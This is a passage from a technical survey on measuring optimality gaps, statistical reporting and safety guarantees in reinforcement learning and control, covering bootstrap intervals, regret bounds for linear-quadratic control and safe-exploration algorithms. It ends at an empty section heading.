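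Two learners can share training seeds as well. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, did this in a simulated economy where a government learns a tax policy, either with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the two versions' outcomes had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which would have left the direction of the effect unclear. Sharma suspects that the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the learning settles into, and that basic income changes only the details within that regime.

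This evidence comes from one simulator, and the correlation can be much lower elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues saw little correlation even between two runs of the same algorithm on the same seeds. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than independent testing. The pairing can also break without anyone noticing. If one controller draws an extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place and the two controllers no longer face the same disturbances. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes how to prevent this by tying each draw to an event instead of its place in the sequence. It also gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces variance.

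### The re-analysis of Atari results

Much of current practice comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score over the games. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms, one of them in two versions, 100 times on each game and tested every trained controller on 100 episodes. They then simulated smaller studies by repeatedly drawing a few runs from the 100. The work, including some extra runs to check the confidence intervals, took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

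The medians were so unstable that published comparisons could rank two algorithms in the wrong order. DER, for example, had a lower published median than OTR but is probably the better algorithm. The median was also biased with few runs. For SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a known percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. They needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvements with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores.

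Some apparent progress came from a change in scoring. The published result for the algorithm CURL was the best of ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older algorithm DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

They recommend a stratified bootstrap for the uncertainty of any summary over M games with N runs each:

1. For each game separately, draw N scores from its N runs with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
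2. Compute the summary, such as the interquartile mean or the thresholded gap, from all M × N drawn scores.
3. Repeat both steps. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

The procedure is stratified because it draws runs within each game, which keeps every game's weight fixed. To test whether the 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, Agarwal and colleagues treated 200 runs of DER as the truth and drew 10,000 smaller sets from them. For summaries over all 26 games, the intervals came close to 95% with 5 to 10 runs per game. With three runs they were too narrow, as expected, since three scores allow only ten different resamples. Accurate intervals for the mean on a single game required at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games 30 were too few. These larger numbers are the better guide for an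 author who tests on a single system.

When only one or two runs per game exist, they suggest drawing the games at random as well. The resulting intervals are much wider and instead indicate how the algorithm might score on a different selection of games.

For the thresholded gap, they plot gap/γ against the target γ. With the scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 50 from the earlier example, the curve is 0 at γ = 0.5, 0.20 at γ = 1, 0.43 at γ = 2 and 0.62 at γ = 10. The gap at a given target adds up the share of runs that miss each score level below the target, so the ranking of two algorithms can depend on the target. On the full Atari benchmark, more runs of Rainbow than of IQN pass any given level below 2, while more runs of IQN pass any given level above 2. Rainbow therefore has the smaller thresholded gap for every target up to 2, but a higher target can reverse the order.

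### Tuning and the choice of test problems

Training seeds may not be the main source of uncertainty. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 controllers with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. The algorithms learned only from recorded data. A score of 1 is the average return in the dataset, so their thresholded gap measures the shortfall from the average performance of whoever produced the data, which may be far from the optimum.

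For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 sets of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Scores varied more between hyperparameter sets than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations, and in 83% after outliers were removed. Among the best quarter of sets, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running five seeds with one untested set of hyperparameters can therefore give a precise estimate of how a badly tuned algorithm performs.

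Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms too. On 49 datasets, BCQ beat IQL when both used published settings or the closest available ones, but IQL overtook it after tuning. On the continuous-control datasets, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle.

The choice of metric sometimes changed which method ranked first. On the simulated walking and balancing tasks known as MuJoCo, IQL had the best interquartile mean, but a method called ACT had the smallest thresholded gap. Across all continuous-control datasets, ACT was best on both metrics.

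Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. In 24.7% of subsets of 10 datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both metrics. This happened in 20.8% of subsets of 15 and about 10% of subsets of 25. Rankings also agreed less between groups of datasets from different sources, such as human operators and scripted planners, than between random groups of the same sizes. A researcher who searches for a favourable selection of test problems has a good chance of finding one that is not suspiciously small.

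Tuning can also make the gap look too small, because the setting that scores best in a search has usually benefited from luck. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, each with 5 runs of 100 episodes and a standard error of 4.7 units. The gap for the best-scoring setting will look about 8.7 units smaller than it is. If the true gap is 5 units, the researcher will report about −3.7, which implies that the controller beats the oracle, although no controller can do so on average. Testing the chosen setting on a fresh set of training seeds removes this bias from the estimate, though the search may still have missed the best setting.

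### When one training run fails

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the thresholded gap as a robust alternative to the mean. It limits the influence of very high scores but not of very low ones. When no score can exceed the target, as with the rescaled Procgen scores, the gap equals one minus the mean and is just as sensitive to bad runs as the mean is. Control costs usually have no upper limit, so a single diverging run can dominate the result.

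Suppose 19 of 20 training runs end with a relative gap of 3% and the other ends with a gap of 5,000%. We define the score as one minus the relative gap, so the oracle scores 1.

| Summary of the 20 runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean relative gap | 253% |
| Thresholded gap at target 1 | 2.53 |
| Median relative gap | 3% |
| Interquartile mean of the relative gap | 3% |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 1,002% |
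| Worst run | 5,000% |

The thresholded gap of 2.53 is the mean of 253% written as a decimal. The interquartile mean does not reflect the failure, and up to five of the 20 runs could fail without changing it. Bootstrapping it does not reveal the failure either, because a resample needs at least six copies of the failed run to change the interquartile mean. This happens in about 3 of 10,000 resamples, so the 95% interval runs from 3% to 3%. For the mean, the interval runs from 3% to about 750%. The lower end is 3% because 36% of the resamples do not contain the failed run.

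In the scalar system, a gap of 3% corresponds to k = 0.5 and a gap of 5,000% to k of about 0.006, which hardly corrects the deviation. With the earlier safety limit of 3, the first controller is unsafe in 9.4 steps per 1,000 and the second in about 740. An interquartile mean of the safety cost would also hide this.

Patterson and colleagues saw such failures when they trained DQN, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of the runs did very badly, so a study with 10 runs would have a 60% chance of including no such run. On another task, a small share of the trained controllers always jumped off a cliff. Patterson and colleagues therefore advise against using the interquartile mean as a way to use fewer runs when testing one algorithm on one task. They consider it more useful for combining results across tasks, some of which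 may be trivially easy or practically impossible.

They found about 30 runs enough to estimate the mean on PuddleWorld, but 30 runs still have a 21% chance of containing no failure. In general, if a share p of training runs fails, N independent runs are all successful with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

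p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If 20 training runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate across runs is about 14%. An author needs 59 clean runs to get the bound below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%. Test episodes cannot replace training runs. If one trained controller completes 10,000 independent episodes without an accident, its accident rate under the test conditions is below 0.03% at the same confidence, but the next training run may produce a different controller.

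The size of a failure also depends on how long each episode runs. A scalar controller with k = 0 that starts on target has a relative gap of about 3,000% after 100 steps and about 31,000% after 1,000. Patterson and colleagues show the same effect in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. When they ended episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the mean performance looked much better and the variation between runs looked much smaller. A count of failures under a stated criterion depends less on such choices than a mean does.

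Patterson and colleagues also recommend tolerance intervals, which show the range that contains a given share of all controllers an algorithm would produce. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval does not shrink to zero width as runs are added. However, it can require many runs. Without assumptions about the distribution, at least 46 runs are needed for the range from the best run to the worst to cover 90% of future runs with 95% confidence.

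### Averaging over environments

Relative gaps can be averaged over environments with different units, but a single environment where the oracle's cost is close to zero can dominate the average. In the following example, the learner does about equally well in B and C in absolute terms.

| Environment | Oracle's cost | Gap | Relative gap | Relative gap with 1 added to the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
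| A | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2.0% |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5,000% | 49.5% |
| Mean | | | 1,669% | 18.7% |

Environment C alone determines the mean. Adding a constant to the denominator reduces the mean, but the result depends on the constant. With 0.1 instead of 1, the mean is 154%. Dividing the total gap by the oracle's total cost gives 2.7%, and two thirds of that comes from A, where the oracle's cost is highest. Ibrahim and colleagues add a small constant, yet some of their average gaps still exceed a thousand times the oracle's cost. Omi and colleagues have a similar problem because the denominator of their scores is the difference between the dataset's return and that of random actions. They excluded degenerate datasets with almost no reward from the analysis. This is reasonable if the author lists the exclusions and decides on them before seeing how the algorithms perform.

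Weighting every environment equally is also a choice, and the resulting mix may not resemble the conditions of use. A suite with ten versions of one task, for example, counts that task ten times. Wu reports that on a standard benchmark for traffic signal control, signals on a fixed schedule ranked fifth of six methods, behind three that used deep reinforcement learning. On models of 345 real intersections in Salt Lake City, with 164 different layouts and settings, the fixed schedule ranked first. If an author knows how often each condition occurs in practice, those frequencies are better weights.

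For safety, an average over environments may be the wrong summary, because good results in one environment do not compensate for an accident in another. The interquartile mean is also weak here because it drops the worst quarter of runs. With 26 environments and 10 runs in each, that is 65 of 260 runs, so a controller could fail every run in six environments and affect the result only by changing which of the other runs count.

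The gap in the worst environment avoids this, but its estimate is noisy and tends to be too high. If 26 environments have the same true gap and each estimate has a standard error of 4.7, the largest estimate will be about nine units too high. A new estimate from fresh runs in that environment corrects the error. A fixed suite may also omit worse environments, so some engineers search for bad conditions deliberately.

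A tail average is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean score of the bottom 25% of runs, although their purpose was to track progress on the hardest games. The equivalent for gaps is the mean of the largest 25%, which was 1,002% in the example with one failed run. It should use individual runs, since averaging within each environment first can dilute a failure. If none of 20 sampled runs fails, the tail average won't reflect failures that occur once in 50 runs.

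### What a report should state

An author who reports an optimality gap should give:

- the oracle, the information it has, and whether its cost is exact, simulated or a bound;
- the number of training runs and of test episodes per run, and whether controllers shared test episodes or noise;
- the interval, and whether it comes from resampling episodes, runs or environments;
- the hyperparameters tried, the rule for choosing among them, and whether the final runs used fresh seeds;
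- the gap in cost units as well as in percent, with any constant in the denominator;
- the time limit of an episode and the treatment of diverging runs;
- the result of every run, the number of failures, and the highest failure rate compatible with that number;
- the result for each environment, the weights, and any environments left out;
- the safety cost of every run, during training as well as afterwards.

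## What theory says about the gap, stability and constraints

A run of 299 training runs without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%. A proof can cover every run, or all but a small share whose size is chosen in advance, but only for systems that satisfy its assumptions. Theorems connect a bounded average gap with stability for linear systems, but safety limits require separate guarantees.

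### The gap as a sum of mistakes

The performance difference lemma divides the optimality gap into the learner's mistakes at single steps. Let V\*(x) be the oracle's expected cost from state x onwards. Let Q\*(x, u) be the expected cost from the same state when the first action is u and the oracle chooses all later ones. The difference Q\*(x, u) − V\*(x) is the price of choosing u. It includes the effect on all later cost, because u changes the state from which the oracle continues. For a task of H steps, the lemma is

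J(π) − J(π\*) = E[ Σₕ (Q\*(xₕ, uₕ) − V\*(xₕ)) ],

where the sum runs from h = 1 to H, and xₕ and uₕ are the learner's own states and actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, gives this version in terms of rewards and credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

The proof adds up the excess cost of each action. On average, the excess cost at step h is the stage cost plus V\*(xₕ₊₁) minus V\*(xₕ). Summing over all steps cancels every V\* except the first, which leaves the learner's total cost minus the oracle's. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) applies the same argument to discounted returns. There the gap is the average excess cost divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 an average excess cost of 0.01 produces a gap of 1.

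In the scalar system, taking action u for one step instead of the oracle's action u\* = −0.618x raises the total cost by 2.618(u − u\*)². For the controller with k = 0.5, the increase is 0.0365x². Its smaller action saves 0.132x² in stage cost but adds 0.168x² to later cost. Under this controller x² averages 1.33, so the gap is 0.0365 × 1.33 ≈ 0.049 per step.

The lemma weights mistakes by how often the learner visits each state, and the oracle may visit quite different states. The controller with k = 0, which never acts, makes a mistake of size x² at each step. Averaging that mistake over a recording of the oracle's run, where x² averages 1.17, gives an estimated gap of 1.17 per step. When the controller runs the system itself, the state drifts without bound and the true gap is infinite.

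### Regret that grows like √T

For linear systems with quadratic costs, the standard guarantee is that cumulative regret grows like √T, where T is the number of steps. The average gap then vanishes while the total keeps growing. If the regret in the scalar system were exactly √T, the figures would be:

| Steps | Total regret | Average gap per step | Relative to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 6.2% |
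| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.62% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.062% |

Such a guarantee limits total regret but not how that regret is distributed across steps. By the formula above, one action that differs from the oracle's by 6.2 adds 100 units of regret. A learner with a regret of 100 over 10,000 steps could therefore have matched the oracle at every step but one, when it pushed the state about 6 units off target, twice the safety limit of 3 used in the earlier examples. Over a million steps, the same guarantee allows a single error of almost 20.

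The rate comes from a trade-off between learning and control. A learner that always applies u = −0.5x to a system x' = ax + bu + w can estimate only the combination a − 0.5b. It cannot tell the scalar example (a = 1, b = 1) from a system with a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, for which the best gain is 0.44 instead of 0.618. To distinguish them, it can add random noise to its actions. Noise of variance s worsens the control objective by about Ts over T steps and reduces the squared error of the estimated model to about 1/(Ts).

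The learner then computes a controller as if its estimated model were exact, a method called certainty equivalence. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that the gap of this controller grows with the square of the estimation error. Over T steps, a gap of about 1/(Ts) adds up to 1/s. Exploration adds about Ts, so the total is about Ts + 1/s, which reaches its minimum of 2√T at s = 1/√T. If the gap were proportional to the error itself, the smallest total would grow as T^(2/3), the rate that Dean and colleagues had reached in 2018.

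*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) shows that no exploration strategy can improve on regret that grows as √T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its upper and lower bounds on regret both scale as √(m²nT), where m is the number of action variables and n is the number of state variables. By this scaling, a system with 3 action variables and 12 state variables has about ten times the regret of a system with one of each.

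The results differ mainly in what the learner must have before it starts. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved the first √T bound in 2011, but nobody knew how to run their algorithm efficiently. *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (Cohen, Koren and Mansour, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm by turning the search for a controller into a convex optimisation problem. It assumes the learner starts with a stabilising controller, one under which deviations die out when nothing disturbs the system. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2022) does not require one.

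| Work | Growth of regret | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári | √T, with a factor exponential in the number of variables | actions can steer the system to any state |
| Cohen and colleagues | √T | known stabilising controller, Gaussian noise, known bounds on the system |
| Simchowitz and Foster | √T, with a matching lower bound | known stabilising controller |
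| Lale and colleagues | √T | some controller can stabilise the system, with known bounds on how well |
| Hazan and colleagues | T^(2/3), against the best fixed linear controller | known stabilising controller, disturbances of limited size |
| Sukhija and colleagues | √T times a factor for the complexity of a nonlinear system | every permitted controller keeps the system's energy bounded |

A known stabilising controller removes much of the danger of early learning. Without one, deviations can grow quickly at the start. In the system x' = 2x + u, a deviation of 1 grows to 1,024 if the learner does nothing for ten steps, and its square adds over a million to the regret. Because this happens once, the added term is a constant, which √T notation omits.

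The constant factor in front of √T also matters. If the regret is C√T, a learner in the scalar system overtakes the fixed controller with k = 0.5 after about 423C² steps, which is 423 steps for C = 1 and about 42,000 for C = 10. In Cohen and colleagues' bound, the factor includes the cube of the number of variables and the fifth power of an upper limit on the optimal cost.

Lale and colleagues shorten the dangerous phase by adding noise to every action until the learner's controllers stabilise the system with high probability. Their algorithm also keeps each controller for a minimum time, because rapid switching between good controllers can make a system unstable. Suppose one controller turns the state (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and another turns it into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). The state shrinks to zero under either controller alone, but alternating between them multiplies it by about 4.5 every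 two steps.

### When a bounded gap implies stability

A controller makes a system asymptotically stable if, without disturbances, the state stays bounded and returns to zero from any starting point. Karapetyan and colleagues proved that a linear controller does this if its regret against the best inputs in hindsight is at most C₀ + C₁T after T steps, for every starting state within a given distance of zero and every sequence of disturbances up to a given size. This condition is weak, since a learner can meet it even if its average gap never shrinks.

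Their proof assumes that some linear controller stabilises the system and that the stage cost is at least a positive multiple of the squared state. It then goes as follows:

1. The stabilising controller's total cost grows at most linearly with T. The oracle's cost is no higher.
2. If the learner's regret also grows at most linearly, so does its total cost.
3. If the learner's loop were not stable, some start or some sequence of small pushes would make the state, and with it the total cost, grow too fast for this.

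The scalar system illustrates the third step. Under a constant push of 1 per step, the controller with k = 0.5 settles at a deviation of 2 and accumulates a cost of about 5,000 over 1,000 steps. With k = 0, the deviation grows by 1 at every step and the cost reaches about 333 million.

For a controller with a fixed gain, regret grows at most linearly if and only if the loop is stable. If the gain changes over time, stability alone does not guarantee this, because deviations may die out so slowly that their sum is infinite. The class of reference controllers must also contain a stabilising one, because an unstable controller can have no regret against an unstable reference.

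The theorem covers only gains that do not depend on past states. Karapetyan and colleagues leave learners that update their gains from observations to future work. Proofs about learners often assume stability. For example, Sukhija and colleagues require that under every permitted controller, the system's expected energy at the next step is at most a fixed fraction of its present energy plus a constant. They argue that when actuators have limited force, as real ones do, only one controller needs to meet this condition, because the others can add only so much energy. Since they assume stability, their low regret is not separate evidence of it.

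Stability also doesn't guarantee small deviations. The controller with k = 0.1 is stable, but it lets the scalar system deviate by more than 3 on about 19% of steps.

### A zero gap with an unstable loop

The theorem fails if the cost does not reflect the state. This happens when the cost leaves out a variable, such as the pressure in a boiler when the cost covers only room temperature and fuel. Discounting can also cause it, because the weight on later states shrinks towards zero. Karapetyan and colleagues describe the discounted case in general terms, and a small system is enough to reproduce it.

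Take x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.2. The state doubles at each step if the controller does nothing. With discounting, the Riccati equation for this system becomes

P = 1 + 0.8P/(1 + 0.2P),

which simplifies to 0.2P² = 1, so P = √5 ≈ 2.236. The optimal gain is 0.4P/(1 + 0.2P) ≈ 0.618. The closed loop is therefore x' = (2 − 0.618)x = 1.382x, and the optimal controller lets the state grow by 38% per step. From x = 1, the deviation is about 25 after 10 steps and over 10 million after 50.

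The discounted cost is still finite because the squared state grows by a factor of 1.91 per step while its weight falls by a factor of 5. The total from x = 1 is 2.236, and this controller has a gap of exactly zero. Without discounting, the optimal gain would be 1.618, which shrinks the state by 62% per step. Under the discounted cost, that stable controller has a relative gap of 67%.

A discount factor of 0.2 is extreme, and for this system any factor above 1/3 gives a stable optimum. But the threshold depends on the system and the penalty on control effort. Anyone who reports a small discounted gap still has to check separately that the loop is stable.

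### Opposite rankings for cost and safety

Among stable controllers, the gap and the rate of safety violations can produce opposite rankings, as they do in the scalar system with the earlier safety limit of 3:

| Controller | Relative gap | Steps beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.94% |
| k = 0.618 (optimum) | 0% | 0.56% |
| k = 1 | 23.6% | 0.27% |

As k rises from 0 to 0.618, the gap and the number of violations both fall. From 0.618 to 1, violations keep falling but the gap widens, so a smaller gap indicates a safer controller only when k is below 0.618.

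None of these controllers is suitable if a single violation is unacceptable. Even the one with k = 1 has a 93% chance of breaking the limit at least once in 1,000 steps. No controller can rule out a violation, because the noise alone sometimes exceeds 3.

### What a penalty mends

The gap covers only the cost the designer wrote down. One remedy is to add a penalty for every unsafe step and compute both the oracle and the gap from the new total. In the scalar system, a penalty of about 50 makes the earlier constrained oracle (k ≈ 0.72, 4.0 unsafe steps per 1,000) the best linear controller. The gap now reflects violations, so a controller can no longer gain by ignoring them.

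The gap still doesn't show how many violations there are. With this penalty, the controllers with k = 0.5 and k = 1 both have a relative gap of about 16%, although the first is unsafe 3.5 times as often. With k = 0.65 the relative gap is only 1.2%, but 4.95 steps per 1,000 are unsafe, almost a quarter more than at the penalised optimum. This is because, near the optimum, the gap grows with the square of the error in k, while the violation rate changes in proportion to the error.

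The designer must also find the right penalty for unsafe steps. Tightening the limit from 4 to 3 unsafe steps per 1,000 raises the necessary penalty from about 50 to about 280, and no penalty brings the rate below the 2.7 that the noise alone causes. Calculating these penalties requires the system's equations and the noise distribution, which the learner lacks. The learner could instead raise the penalty until unsafe steps become rare enough, but it would have to take unsafe steps to find the right value.

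### Constrained regret

Constrained regret leaves safety out of the price and makes it a condition. In terms of costs, the cumulative regret of Wendl and colleagues is

R(N) = Σₙ [J(πₙ) − J(π_c\*)], with S(πₙ) ≤ d in every episode n,

where the sum runs over N episodes, π_c\* is the constrained oracle, S is the expected safety cost and d is the safety budget. As long as the condition holds, no term can be negative.

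Weaker definitions limit only the total excess over the budget across all episodes. Suppose the budget is 4 unsafe steps per episode, and a learner's expected counts in four episodes are 0, 8, 0 and 8. If safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, the total excess is zero, the same as for a learner with 4 in every episode. If only positive excesses count, the total is 8. The definition above applies the limit to every episode, so this learner violates it.

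A limit on the expected safety cost of an episode still permits an unsafe episode. The algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses this leeway by choosing at random, at the start of each episode, between a controller known to be safe and a new one under trial. If the safe controller's expected safety cost is at most 2 and the new one's may be as high as 10, choosing the safe controller 75% of the time meets a limit of 4, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. "Hard constraints" in the title means that the expectation, taken before the random choice, stays within the limit in every episode. About one episode in four still runs under the new controller, whose expected safety cost may be as high as 2.5 times the limit.

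In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) require every state to be safe, because they consider guarantees in expectation insufficient when one violation can cause damage.

### The price of safety in every episode

The safe controller that a learner starts with may be only barely safe. Let m₀ be the margin by which its expected safety cost stays below the budget, and let m₁ be the largest margin that any controller could achieve. With a small m₀, the algorithm must choose the safe controller most of the time, and learns slowly. Zuo and Stradi therefore have it first search for a controller with a margin of at least m₁/2, still within the budget in every episode, and use that one for the rest of the run. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

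√T/m₁ + 1/(m₀m₁).

The paper also proves that any algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every episode has at least this much regret on some problem. With m₀ = 0.01, m₁ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000. The same method without the search would have a bound of order √T/m₀, or 100,000.

The result holds for finitely many states and actions, and for losses that an opponent may change between episodes. It requires a starting controller with a known margin. An earlier algorithm by Stradi and colleagues starts without one, but it violates the constraint while it searches, and the total violation may grow with 1/m₁⁴.

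### SOOPER's guarantee

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, handles continuous states and nonlinear systems. It also relies on a safe starting controller, for example one trained in a simulator. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost still to come if it takes that action and then hands over to the safe controller. If the sum reaches the budget, it hands over immediately instead of taking the action.

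The learner trains in a model of the system. Each simulated episode ends when the safe controller would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward that controller would still collect. Ending early is therefore worthwhile only if the learner cannot safely do better by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads the learner to gather data that will later allow less conservative behaviour.

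Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in all episodes. They also bound the constrained regret over N episodes by a multiple of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much could be learned about the system from the data. For very smooth systems, Γ grows only like a power of log N, so the average gap shrinks to zero. Their proof divides the regret into a part from learning in the model and a part from handing over too early, both of which shrink as the model improves.

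The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- the starting controller respects the budget under every model of the system that is plausible at the outset;
- the model is calibrated, meaning that the true system lies within its stated uncertainty throughout;
- the noise is Gaussian, and the learner has known limits on how abruptly the system, the reward and the safety cost can change;
- the constrained oracle stays strictly below the budget, though possibly by a tiny amount.

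Calibration is the hardest of these to check. If the model is overconfident, the estimate of future safety cost may be too low and the hand-over may come too late. In practice, the algorithm measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, a method the theorem does not cover.

The safety cost is also discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe event at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same event at the start, so late violations are hard to see, like the instability above. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets and limits on particular states as open problems.

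### Limits on every state

Murali and colleagues guarantee that, with a probability chosen in advance, the system never enters an unsafe state. Their learner knows the layout of a finite map and how it can move there, but not which places are safe. It starts from a few safe places and knows a constant L that limits how fast safety can change with distance. For example, if L is 0.08 per unit and measurements show that a place is at least 0.4 above the safety threshold, every place within 5 units must also be safe. The learner adds such a place to those it may visit only if a safe path leads there and back. Each addition relies on an earlier one, so the proof is by induction, and it fails if the true constant is larger than L.

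After exploring, the learner looks for the most rewarding behaviour within the places it has certified. Its discounted return is then at most 2b/(1 − γ) below the best safe return, where b is the remaining measurement error. This error is at least L times the width over which the method averages its measurements. With the settings used in the experiments (L = 0.08, a width of 1 and γ = 0.99), the bound is therefore at least 16, or 0.16 of reward per step.

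On a terrain map of Mars where slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, the algorithm had no violations and reached a mean reward of 0.98. An older method had one violation. The paper also reports 1,979 certified places, which can't be right as printed because its 40 × 40 map has only 1,600.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption that the learner knows the system's dynamics. Every state and action must satisfy the constraints at all times, and the system never resets. The noise must be bounded, because Gaussian noise would eventually violate any such constraint. The other assumptions resemble SOOPER's, except that the learner starts with a safe set of states instead of a safe controller. Under every plausible model, a known controller can keep the system in this set, and the learner can steer between any two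 states in the set within a fixed time.

The learner acts only on plans that stay within the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model. Among these, it searches for one that would reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the system follows the plan, the learner takes a measurement there. If the system strays from the plan by more than noise and small errors could explain, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the data collected help to correct it.

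Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the limits always hold and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. Their reward-seeking version, SageDynX, doesn't need to explore everything, because it stops once the reward it can guarantee is close enough to the best reward that any plausible model allows. The final controller's reward is then within Kε of the oracle's, where ε is the chosen tolerance and K is a constant above 10. Noise restricts how small ε can be. Unlike SOOPER's theorem, this one bounds only the final controller's gap, so the learner may earn little reward while it explores.

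### Safe controllers that safe learning cannot reach

The oracle in this theorem is weaker than the constrained oracle. Prajapat and colleagues compare the learner only with controllers that it could reach from its initial safe ones by gradual changes, staying safe at every step. The learner may be unable to find other safe controllers without trying unsafe ones. For example, a drone may know a safe route to the left of a pillar when an equally safe one passes on the right. If it gradually shifts its route to the right, some route in between hits the pillar, so this kind of safe exploration can never find the right-hand route. The rover of Murali and colleagues faces the same problem if a safe plateau lies beyond a slope that it must not climb.

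If π_r is the best controller within reach, the gap to the constrained oracle is

J(π) − J(π_c\*) = [J(π) − J(π_r)] + [J(π_r) − J(π_c\*)].

Further learning can close the first part of the gap. The second part exists because the learner never takes an unsafe step while learning, and only a better starting point, such as a second safe route found in a simulator, can reduce it. For example, if the left route costs 12 and the right one costs 10, a learner that has mastered the left route has no gap to the oracle in the theorem but a 20% relative gap to the constrained oracle.

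## Experiments in which the optimum is known

The theorems don show how large a gap standard algorithms leave in practice. Measuring it requires problems with a known optimum. Control engineers construct such problems by choosing a solution and working backwards, and inventory researchers solve small problems exactly. In the engineers' experiments, the gap between standard algorithms and the optimum was 16 to 14,600 times the oracle's cost. The best inventory controllers came within a fraction of a percent of the optimum.

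### Building a problem around its solution

The usual task in optimal control is to find V\*(s), the lowest expected cost from each state s onwards, for a given system and cost. This is rarely feasible for nonlinear systems with more than a few state variables. In converse optimality, the designer instead chooses V\* first and then constructs a system for which it is correct. Earlier versions of the method covered systems without noise, and Ibrahim and colleagues extended it to systems with Gaussian noise and discounted costs.

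Their systems have the form

s' = f(s) + g(s)a + w,

where a is the action, w is the noise, and g(s) determines how strongly each action affects each state variable. The drift f(s) is where the system would go without control or noise, and it is the part that the designer constructs. When all costs are quadratic, the construction has six steps:

1. Choose the stage cost sᵀQs + aᵀRa, the discount factor γ, the noise covariance Σ and the function g. Also choose a matrix P, which fixes the optimal cost as V\*(s) = sᵀPs + b. P must be at least as large as Q, because future costs cannot be negative.
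2. Find the best action for a given drift by setting the derivative of aᵀRa + γ(f + ga)ᵀP(f + ga) to zero. The result is a\* = −γB⁻¹gᵀPf, with B = R + γgᵀPg.
3. Substitute this action. The expression then equals fᵀHf, with H = γ(P − γPgB⁻¹gᵀP).
4. Require that V\* equals the stage cost plus the discounted future cost. This leaves one condition on the drift, sᵀ(P − Q)s = fᵀHf.
5. Satisfy the condition with f(s) = H^(−1/2) S(s) (P − Q)^(1/2) s. Here S(s) is any rotation or reflection. It may change from state to state, which makes the system nonlinear, and it cancels out of fᵀHf.
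6. Set b = γ tr(PΣ)/(1 − γ). The noise adds only this constant and does not change the best action.

The same recipe produces the scalar system from the earlier sections. With Q, R and g equal to 1 and no discounting, an average cost per step replaces b. Choosing P = 1.618 gives H = P/(1 + P) = 0.618, and P − Q is also 0.618, so the condition in step 4 becomes f² = x². One solution is f = x, which is the earlier scalar system. Another is f = |x|, a nonlinear system with the same optimal cost, for which the oracle is u = −0.618|x|. Choosing P = 3 instead gives a drift of 1.63x, and the system diverges without control.

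For the quadratic case, the formula given by Ibrahim and colleagues makes the best action linear in f(s), so it is generally nonlinear in s, as the example with |x| shows. They nonetheless list linear optimal controllers among the limitations of this case.

### Three checks and two families of systems

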